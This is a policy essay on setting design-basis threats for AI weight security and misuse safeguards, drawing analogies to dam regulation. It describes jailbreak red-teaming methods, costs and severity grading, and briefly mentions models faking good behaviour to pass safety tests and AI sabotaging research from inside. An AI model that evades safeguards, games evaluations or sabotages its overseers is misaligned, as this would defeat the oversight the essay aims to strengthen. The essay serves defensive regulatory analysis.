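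Judging by its list of attackers, Anthropic was aiming for somewhere between SL2 and SL3. The list included crime syndicates and terrorist organisations, as SL3 does, but left out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic met that target.

Failures are easier to observe. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model and possibly a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

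### A sample clause

A clause for Class 3 models might read:

> This clause applies to any model that the developer expects to reach Class 3, from the first day of training. The operation described below must have no more than a 5% chance of obtaining a usable copy of the weights. The attackers are 100 people with professional experience of hacking, intelligence work and physical entry. They have one year and $10 million, in addition to the tools and infrastructure of a leading state agency. They may use any AI system they can obtain. They start with no access of their own to the developer's systems or buildings, but one employee of their choice, who may be authorised to handle the weights, helps them throughout. The developer may rely only on measures that take effect before a usable copy has left its control. The national security agency is responsible for defending against larger operations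 and those with more than one insider.

The clause says "usable copy" because a thief might manage with a compressed or slightly incomplete version.

The 5% is a placeholder, and it applies to a single operation. If three states each mounted an independent operation, the chance of at least one succeeding could be up to 14%. Whoever sets the figure therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how many serious attempts to expect. The intelligence agencies are probably best placed to advise on this, and they could revise their advice each year without changing the description of the attacker.

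For Class 2, the drafter could substitute ten experienced professionals with six months and $1 million, and add a separate case of a researcher acting alone. An authority could afford to commission a real attack by such a team every year.

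## Choosing the misuse attempt that deployed safeguards must withstand

Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker the whole model at once, but an attacker who misuses the public service gets one answer at a time and may need dozens before he can hurt anyone. How long he keeps trying therefore matters as much as his skill, and a rule about misuse has to specify both.

### Writing the scenario

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. The developer follows five steps: stating the requirement its safeguards must meet, including the threat actor and the risk scenario; describing the safeguards; gathering evidence that they work; planning how to keep checking them after release; and arguing that the evidence and plan are sufficient.

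Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through these steps for a hypothetical developer. Their attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if he spends more than two weeks on it. That is already more specific than most published policies, but a tester would need more. Here is a fuller version of the clause about two graduates, again with placeholder figures:

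> The safeguards must stop two computer science graduates with no training in biology from using the model to plan the release of a listed pathogen. Each may work 200 hours over thirty days. Together they have $20,000, which they may spend on jailbreaks, outside help and other AI systems. They start with two ordinary paid accounts and may open more if they can pass the developer's identity checks. They succeed if, for half of the forty requests on a sealed list, they obtain an answer at least 80% as useful as the one the model would give without safeguards.

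The pair's aim determines the list of requests, which specialists in the threat have to write. Writing the list is manageable for a weapon with a few known routes. Hacking has far more routes, so Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is unusually easy or close to innocent work. If the testers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with other hacking tasks.

The design-basis threat should list the attacker's skill with the weapon separately from their skill at jailbreaking, as Anthropic does when it grades jailbreaks. The graduates, for example, know nothing about pathogens but might be good at jailbreaking.

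The success criterion is the easiest part to get wrong. A single forbidden answer may be worthless, and so may a plan missing one step that nobody can supply. A threshold of half the list is therefore crude, and the specialists should mark any requests that the plan can't do without.

Safeguards on a Class 3 model, the class for pandemic-scale harm, must withstand an attacker with more resources, such as the well-funded team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Such a team could hire people who break safeguards for a living, so a test with two graduates would provide little evidence about whether the team would succeed.

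Drafters may also miss scenarios that capability tests don't suggest. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* works backward from imagined attacks to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have contributed to them. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

### What developers' frameworks specify

Few companies have published anything close to this. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, so unrealistic criteria can't fully explain the low marks.

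All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. OpenAI's promise of "robust" safeguards has the same problem. However, the scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy.

Newer versions have fixed only some of this. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers' updated frameworks were fuller but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Anthropic's newer definitions are clearer about whom the model would help, but they don't cover the effort put into defeating the safeguards, so a tester would still have to guess how many hours and how much money to allow for that.

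### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

If skilled people in a test need 100 hours to get what they want from a model, that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the model is safe to release. Clymer and colleagues' main contribution is a method for converting the hours into an estimate of harm.

The developer first hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards. For each member, it plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled. It pays contractors a bonus for doing damage, drops those who do much worse than their colleagues, and gives none of them shares in the company. The team may use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. It may also take the requests in any order, which makes its job easier than a real attacker's.

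Banning testers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their hours. The penalty is the time it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which a separate team measures.

The next step is the uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI assistant adds. In simplified notation, the risk in any situation is

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

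where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates this once with the safeguarded assistant and once with no assistant. The difference is the uplift. (The paper's printed formula for the second case uses the curve for an assistant without safeguards. This must be a slip, since the uplift could then never be positive.)

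Safeguards reduce the risk by stretching *p*(*t*) over a longer time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan requires 60 answers and a novice can use three a day. Without safeguards, he needs 20 days. If the red team's results imply that he would lose another 30 days to refusals and bans, he needs 50 days for the same chance of success. If 40% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 10% would persist for 50, the safeguards have cut the number who persist long enough by three-quarters.

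The red team keeps working after release because a new jailbreak can suddenly undo the safeguards. The developer promises to act within a month of learning that the risk is on course to exceed its limit, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, and the risk took three months to pass the limit. One month was therefore fast enough, but only because the simulated attacks were slow. The researchers offer no solution for attacks that a novice could finish within days, which they leave to future work.

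The safety case combines these claims into one argument. It must also show that the model poses no comparable danger by any other route, that the test safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the developer will keep the deployed safeguards in place.

### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, the model treats attempts as independent, although attackers share jailbreaks. The simulation of a universal jailbreak accounts for some of this sharing but assumes that the jailbreak's release wouldn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if it is widely reported.

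The model also assumes that an AI assistant affects risk only by saving time. This would be wrong if the assistant caught a mistake the novice would never have noticed, however long he worked. The model further assumes that he makes the same requests with or without safeguards, but he could save time by asking only for what he can't find elsewhere.

The comparison between testers and attackers is also weaker than it looks, because the case requires red-teamers to be more competent on average than individual novices, but the public may contain someone better than all of them. If one user in 10,000 had a talent for jailbreaking, a million users would include about a hundred such people, and a randomly chosen group of 50 would probably include none. Hiring testers for skill and opening a bounty to the public both help bring such people into the testing.

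The hardest input to defend is how long attackers will persist, *f*(*t*), because it comes from surveying experts. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for directly measuring how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. Such measurements could improve the estimate of *p*(*t*) but would do little for *f*(*t*), because a volunteer's patience reveals little about that of someone who wants to kill people.

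The argument relies partly on a 2025 judgment that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgment is probably outdated, and a developer would need to show that it holds for every new model.

### A hundred attackers a year

The uncertainties are easier to see in a simpler calculation. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack, 5% of them persist until they get past the safeguards, and each of those has a 1% chance of success with the model's help. The expected number of attacks is

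100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 per year

or one every 20 years on average. Some of these attackers might have succeeded anyway. If their chance without the model were 0.2%, the model would be adding 0.04 attacks per year.

Suppose the regulator wants no more than 0.001 attacks per year, the frequency of the 1,000-year flood. With the other two guesses unchanged, the regulator could allow only 0.1% of attackers, or one person per decade, to get past the safeguards. The next table changes the guesses one at a time, then all together.

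| Guess changed | Attacks per year | Persistence that would give 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 10 attackers | 0.005 | 1% |
| 1,000 attackers | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 1% persist | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 20% persist | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% chance of success | 0.005 | 1% |
| 10% chance of success | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| All three low | 0.0001 | 10% |
| All three high | 20 | 0.001% |

The lowest and highest answers differ by a factor of 200,000. Twenty attacks a year is clearly too high, because people would have noticed that many, but experience rules out little else. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, sets out an agenda of open questions, so an agreed method is unlikely soon.

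Even 0.001 is lenient by dam standards. The Bureau of Reclamation's threshold for a failure that would kill 200 people is 5 in a million per year. To meet that threshold here, the safeguards would have to stop all but one in 200,000 attackers, which no red team could demonstrate.

Translating persistence into hours requires another guess, about how quickly attackers give up. Suppose 5% of attackers would spend at least 40 hours on the safeguards, and the safeguards must outlast all but 0.1%. If the number still trying falls by the same proportion every hour, the safeguards must hold for 92 hours. If it instead halves each time the hours double, they must hold for 2,000. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic, though a few extremely persistent attackers could make it the second.

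A leaked jailbreak could also add more expected attacks than there are in an ordinary year. If one circulated for a month, and everyone who started an attempt that month could use it until they finished, those attackers alone would account for about 0.08 expected attacks. A quick fix would interrupt some of them, which is the reason for the one-month promise.

A regulator should therefore use the calculation to choose the scenario, rather than write 0.001 into a rule and ask developers to prove they meet it. Someone who decides on 400 hours of work and $20,000 can publish the guesses about attackers behind those figures, and others can dispute the guesses. The developer has to pass only the test, which has a definite result.

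### How much effort current safeguards withstand

Safeguards have improved a good deal, though not everywhere. Clymer and colleagues cite joint testing by the American and British institutes in 2024 as evidence that models at the time were highly vulnerable. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's classifiers defended against universal jailbreaks across thousands of hours of red-teaming.

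By the following year, the differences between companies were large. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, under a sixtieth of the graduates' budget. Neither of these two models would have come close to meeting the sample clause.

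Gray Swan, which runs public red-teaming competitions, has newer figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini's figure for biological weapons was 6.2%.

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 12 attempts on Gemini's chemical safeguards, or about 50 on Astra's. Neither would take long. But one break wouldn't give him a complete plan, and an attacker who needs dozens of answers will give the developer many chances to ban him. These results are good for comparing models but don't show whether either model's safeguards would stop the two graduates.

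Bounty programmes come closer to the scenario because participants can work for weeks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave finds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Their bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require researchers to be accepted and sign non-disclosure agreements, and researchers can't see how the companies will grade their findings. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, reports that the companies dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixes even when dealing with established organisations. If a bounty programme receives few reports, the safeguards may therefore be strong, or the best jailbreakers may have stayed away.

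### Grading the jailbreaks people find

Developers and outsiders could argue less about how severe a jailbreak is if they used the same scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed one modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software flaws. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, and how easy it is to deploy.

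Anthropic had already published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, covered on 3 July. The two proposals may differ in detail, but Anthropic's shows how such a rating can work. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- How many different tasks or targets does it work on?
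- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could he find or obtain it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the attacker gains nothing new, the jailbreak stays at level 0 regardless of the other answers. Assessors may raise the final level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

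Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today would score 0, because every scanner detects it.

This makes sense for an old software flaw, but if the "tools he already has" include rival models, the scale has the same problem as marginal risk. The regulator should again count only help that nobody can withdraw.

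With that change, a severity scale could complement the misuse scenario. The scenario determines whether a model is ready for release, and the scale would determine how quickly the developer must respond to jailbreaks people find afterwards. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. The government would need such a scale to do this consistently.

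### The cost of refusing legitimate users

A developer can make almost any safeguard stricter by refusing more requests. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a "safety margin". The margin covers many harmless requests that the company would prefer to allow but blocks in case its classifiers have misjudged them. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Suppose legitimate users ask a model a million biology questions a week (all figures here are invented). A stricter classifier would raise wrongful refusals from 0.5% to 3% of these questions, an increase of 25,000 a week. It would also cut the share of attackers who get past the safeguards from 5% to 0.5%. In the example of 100 attackers, expected attacks would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 per year. If each attack would kill 1,000 people, the stricter classifier would save an average of 45 lives a year.

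It would also cause 1.3 million extra refusals a year. At five minutes lost per refusal, that is about 108,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 54 people. The tradeoff looks very good under these assumptions, but with only 10 attackers and a 0.1% chance of success, the same refusals would save less than one life every two years. The calculation also assumes that every refusal wastes five minutes, though one that delays a vaccine could do far more harm.

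The trade-off is harder in cybersecurity because the refused user is often a defender. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore asks developers to weigh the benefits to defenders. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to allow routine work, such as debugging and installing patches, and to block ransomware. The company calls the category in between high-risk dual use, which includes breaking into a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A hired tester and a criminal can make requests that look the same.

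Tests should therefore measure both kinds of error. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that does this by combining refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. A regulator could require developers to report wrongful refusals alongside red-team results. Otherwise, a developer could pass the misuse test with a model that refuses too many legitimate questions to be useful to biologists.

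### Trusted access

Refusals do less harm to legitimate users if the developer knows who is asking. Under trusted access, the developer verifies certain users and gives them help that it refuses to everyone else. Clymer and colleagues mention university virologists, whom a developer could identify and authorise, and ban if they broke the rules. Anthropic expected to keep blocking high-risk cyber work on Fable 5 until it had better ways of giving access only to "known good actors".

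This lets the developer be strict with the public without losing its most valuable users, but it creates a second group of possible attackers. Suppose 5,000 scientists have trusted accounts, and in an average year one of them misuses the account or loses control of it. A trained biologist with the model's full help might have a 10% chance of a successful attack. That would mean 0.1 successful attacks per year, twice the figure for the public service in the earlier example.

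The developer can reduce this risk by limiting each scientist to the help their project needs, keeping logs, and asking a second person at the institution to approve unusual requests. It should also check more than an employer's name. A rule that accepted only large institutions would be easy to apply but would shut out independent researchers and small security firms, some of whom find flaws that others miss.

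A developer that offers trusted access therefore needs a separate misuse scenario for it. The attacker might be a virologist or a criminal who has hijacked a virologist's account, and in either case he might have two weeks before anyone at the university notices. The safeguards can't rely on refusing his requests, because the account is authorized to make them, so the test should measure how much he can obtain before the developer cuts him off.

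## Handling models and developers that fall short

Some developers will fail these tests. In July 2026, FAR.AI's testers got past the safeguards of two leading models for less than $300 each. RAND's researchers didn't think anyone could yet reach the top level of security for model weights. If a rule doesn't say what happens after a failure, everyone has to improvise, as FERC did at Edenville Dam, where it set one deadline after another for more than a decade.

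### Five responses to a shortfall

A developer whose safeguards fall short can delay the model's release, restrict who uses it, add interim measures, seek a lower design-basis threat level, or release the model anyway and disclose the problem.

Delay protects the public best, at least against misuse. The release pause that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was one of three delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company held the models back because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and that it limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The company also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*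 (Lotz, 2026). Delaying pretraining, the first major stage of training, also protects against theft because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet.

Anthropic paused the release of its next AI model and said its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It didn't say which attacker the classifiers would have to stop, so outsiders can't tell when the pause ought to end. A delay helps only if people use the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

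Restricting access preserves some of the model's benefits. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software flaws for general release. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without the strict biological and cyber safeguards. But Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* also reports that Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 more organisations. A restriction should therefore limit how many users get access as well as specify who qualifies.

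Interim measures, such as closer monitoring or tighter usage limits, let a service continue while the developer finishes the permanent work. They can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin reported in August. Such an expense is useful to a regulator because it gives the company a reason to replace the measure with something better.

Lowering the design-basis threat level is sometimes correct, since the original estimate may have been too high. Dam engineers do the same when a better rainfall study produces a smaller design flood. But a developer that can't meet the standard may be too quick to conclude that the threat was exaggerated.

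The case for letting a developer proceed if it discloses that its safeguards fall short is that the model may do enough good to justify its risks, and that companies will hide their failures if admitting them always means stopping. Disclosure lets legislators and customers respond, but it doesn't stop an attacker in the meantime.

### Narrowing the threat days before the standard applied

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-documented example of a developer revising its own requirements, because the company publishes each version with a list of changes. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

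Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders (those who could get access to the weights) and every insider working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about many people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. For models that could automate AI research, it mainly worried that the AI would sabotage the company's work from inside, which could happen without any theft.

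The argument about weapons is plausible but incomplete. An employee who posted the weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but could not undo a leak. How much this matters depends on how likely an employee is to leak the weights, and the change log contains no estimate of that.

The timing makes the revision harder to judge. The change was probably an honest correction if Anthropic could already have met the older standard, but if it couldn't, the company moved the standard to match its defences. Outsiders can't tell which from the published explanation, much as they couldn't tell why the nuclear commission removed certain weapons from its design-basis threat in 2003. A regulator could prevent this uncertainty by refusing to lower a threat level in the 90 days before a developer has to meet it. A developer that thought the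 level was wrong could still openly apply for a deferral.

### From a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, was a much larger change. It separated the commitments Anthropic would keep regardless of what its rivals did from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-funded team develop novel weapons, for example, Anthropic promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses, while security at about SL4 became a recommendation.

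Anthropic gave up a firm promise mainly because of the collective action problem mentioned earlier, in which a careful developer that pauses alone lets careless ones set the pace of development. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI describes another reason, which should worry anyone drafting a strict rule. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to make that finding, and the public could get a misleading picture of the risk.

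The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead, rather than starting with strong requirements and relaxing them if its rivals are lax.

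GovAI's researchers at first disliked the change. They thought that breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn attention and badly damaged trust in Anthropic, whereas admitting to unacceptable risk in a report and then defending the decision to go ahead would not. They also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They added that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

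GovAI became more favourable after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. GovAI preferred an honest retreat to either. It also noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any protection already in place, and valued the new Risk Reports and the roadmap of safety goals. Its remaining objection was that Anthropic sets those goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

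GovAI is right that a promise nobody expects a company to keep is worth little. But the old policy at least identified a point at which Anthropic was supposed to stop, and a legislator could have copied it into law. The new policy provides much more information about risk but is less definite about what the company must do in response.

Anthropic has made four revisions since. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the novel-weapons threshold in May. Version 3.4, in July, reduced the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 was still current on 2 December.

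GovAI had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even under its old promise to do so. Nine months after dropping that promise, Anthropic delayed a release and a training run. This is decent evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule, though outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by waiting. When StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors don't seem to have expected much damage.

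Anthropic still asks more of the industry than of itself. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and said Anthropic would try 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Fourteen days is too short to finish most security work, but trying it could show whether a longer wait is practical.

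### Clauses that depend on a rival

All three leading developers have provisions that depend on what their competitors do.

| Developer | If a rival... | then the developer... |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | may adjust its own requirements |
| Google | already offers similar capabilities with few mitigations | may conclude that its own release adds little risk |
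| Anthropic | is clearly not close to a highly capable model, and nor is anyone else | must delay its own until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Anthropic | has strong safety measures, as do all others with such models | must match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic | adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

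The two Anthropic clauses that can require a delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model's ability to help novices make weapons wouldn't trigger either clause.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It promises to confirm that the risks have actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's (OpenAI). Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but its September announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 version.

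These conditions are better than weakening safeguards without saying so, but the last one sets a very low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards could stop an attacker with $20,000 and a rival's failed against one with $300, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only an attacker with $400 and still be more protective than the rival. The check on overall risk might prevent this, but it also considers only the risk a developer adds, which lets every developer cite the others' weakness.

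A regulator can change what such escape clauses permit while keeping what is useful in them. A developer that sees a rival release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards should report it, with evidence, and keep its own safeguards in place while the authority investigates. In its older escape clause, Anthropic similarly said it would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for action.

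Developers could also agree to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when evaluations found dangerous capabilities in one company's model, other developers should pause related work too, and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. Amodei now wants legislation that could block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the rule applied to every developer, most of the collective-action argument for exceptions would disappear, though it would still apply to competition from countries outside the rule.

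### Why dam deferrals are a poor excuse

A dam owner saves money by putting off a new spillway, but doesn't risk losing the site to a competitor by building it on time. Boyce Hydro never had to argue that a more reckless company would take over its dams on the Tittabawassee if it stopped to do repairs. An AI developer can make that kind of argument about pausing to fix its safeguards, and a regulator has to take it seriously.

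One LessWrong reader, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's position with rough odds. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This conclusion depends on the 20-point gap, which is hard to check. It is also an argument against stopping permanently, and most shortfalls call for a delay of weeks or months. Suppose a six-week delay had a 5% chance of making Anthropic lose its lead. On the same odds, that risk would lower the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, so the delay would be worthwhile if the extra safety work raised the 80% by slightly more than that.

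How much a developer loses by delaying also depends on why it wants to lead. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, for example because people who choose to work at Anthropic for its safety measures give that reason to the employers they turn down. But he concedes that leading also accelerates the field, and that a company can influence others to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cites this concession in arguing against him. If a company can still improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, it loses less by falling a few weeks behind than the collective-action argument suggests.

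A developer has less excuse than a dam owner for falling short. A deficient dam already exists, and people downstream are in danger while the owner and the regulator discuss what to do. Nobody outside the company can misuse a model before its release. A regulator considering a new model can therefore make delaying its release the default, an option FERC never had at Edenville.

### Weights that anyone can download

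After release, the options depend on whether the developer still controls the weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it announced that the US government had ordered it to block access for all foreign nationals, reportedly after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak. Anthropic said that complying meant, in practice, suspending the model for everyone. Anthropic disagreed with the order, and the suspension was disruptive, but the episode shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own service.

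It was less clear what would bring the model back. The administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak first, but the commentary *AI #173* argued that this was impossible, because a model that can write secure code also has skills useful for attacks. Anthropic said probably no developer could make a model perfectly robust to jailbreaks. With a stated threat level, the two sides could have determined whether an attacker within that level was able to find and use the jailbreak, even if they couldn't determine whether it was fixed.

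Such an order wouldn't work for a model whose weights were already on thousands of private computers. As with stolen weights, the developer can no longer screen requests or ban accounts, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. If a model's weights can be downloaded, safeguards that depend on the developer's control of the service therefore shouldn't count towards meeting the requirement.

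In the earlier example, 100 people a year attempted a mass-casualty attack, and each who got past the safeguards had a 1% chance of success. Without safeguards, all 100 would get that far, and the expected number of attacks would be one a year. If the model stayed useful for three years, the total would be

100 × 0.01 × 3 = 3 attacks

compared with about 0.08 from a jailbreak that circulated for a month on a hosted service. The downloadable model is about 36 times worse, mainly because nobody can end the exposure.

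The threat level therefore has to be settled before release and cover later attackers too. Cheaper laboratory equipment or better tools could raise a model's class two years after release, when the developer can no longer respond. A reasonable test would be to give a skilled team the weights, a budget for retraining and the best tools available, then class the model by what the team could get it to do. To allow for future improvements, the regulator could require the result to be well below the threshold for Class 2, which is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

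This would probably prevent developers from publishing the weights of any Class 2 or Class 3 model unless they could remove the dangerous ability itself. That is a serious drawback for researchers who want to study these models and for users who don't want to send private data to a company. A developer could reduce this drawback by first offering the model as a hosted service for six months. If nobody found a dangerous use in that time, the case for publishing the weights would be stronger, though not conclusive.

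### Terms for a deferral

A regulator will sometimes have good reasons to let a developer continue below the required level. Hospitals may depend on a hosted model, for instance, or a new jailbreak may have defeated safeguards that passed a month earlier. The following terms, again with placeholder figures, are meant to keep such a deferral from becoming permanent:

A developer that reports a shortfall before anyone else does may apply for one deferral of up to 90 days, unless the model's weights have been published. The application must identify the attacker whom the safeguards failed to stop, give a date for each remaining piece of work, and name the executive responsible. The deferral starts once a named official has signed it and an independent tester has confirmed that the interim measures work. The official must publish the decision, the reasons and the dates within seven days, leaving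 out details that would help an attacker. The official may extend the deferral once, by 30 days. Until it ends, the developer may not widen access to the model or release a more capable one. When it ends, the developer must suspend the model and move its weights to offline storage, unless an independent test shows that the safeguards meet the required level. Time spent on a deferral also counts toward the limit for any successor model.

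Anthropic's roadmap is a useful precedent for a dated plan. It set a public deadline of 1 January 2027 for a better method of finding jailbreaks, and the company met that goal almost three months early (Anthropic). But the company describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and the main consequence of missing one would be embarrassment.

How much time a regulator can safely give a developer depends on the interim measures. In the example above, a hosted model whose safeguards had failed completely would lead to about 0.25 expected attacks in 90 days. Measures that stopped 80% of attackers would cut this to 0.05. A regulator can therefore give a developer with strong interim measures more time for the same risk, but should probably require a developer with none to suspend the model at once.

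The named approver has to stake their reputation on the decision. Nobody had to answer for the total delay at Edenville, so the approver should state how long the shortfall has lasted since the first failed test, including time under earlier models. Otherwise a developer could reset this count to zero every few months by releasing a new model.

**The automatic consequence** matters most, because it changes what happens if the regulator does nothing. FERC had to decide to act against Boyce Hydro, and until it did, the dam stayed as it was. With an automatic consequence, the official would have to act to keep the model running. The consequence should also reduce the danger while leaving the developer able to pay for the repair. Revoking Edenville's licence damaged the owner's ability to pay, whereas suspending one model usually leaves the company with others to sell.

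The limits on wider access and new releases are meant to prevent a developer that skimped on safeguards from using its deferral to win customers from a rival that paid for them on time. Dam regulators can be lenient with one owner without putting another at a disadvantage, but an AI regulator usually can't.

Strict terms could make developers reluctant to look for failures, as GovAI argued about the old thresholds. The draft therefore offers a deferral only to a developer that reports its own shortfall. A developer that waits for an outsider to find the problem would face immediate suspension. This incentive works only if outsiders test often enough that developers expect the problem to be found.

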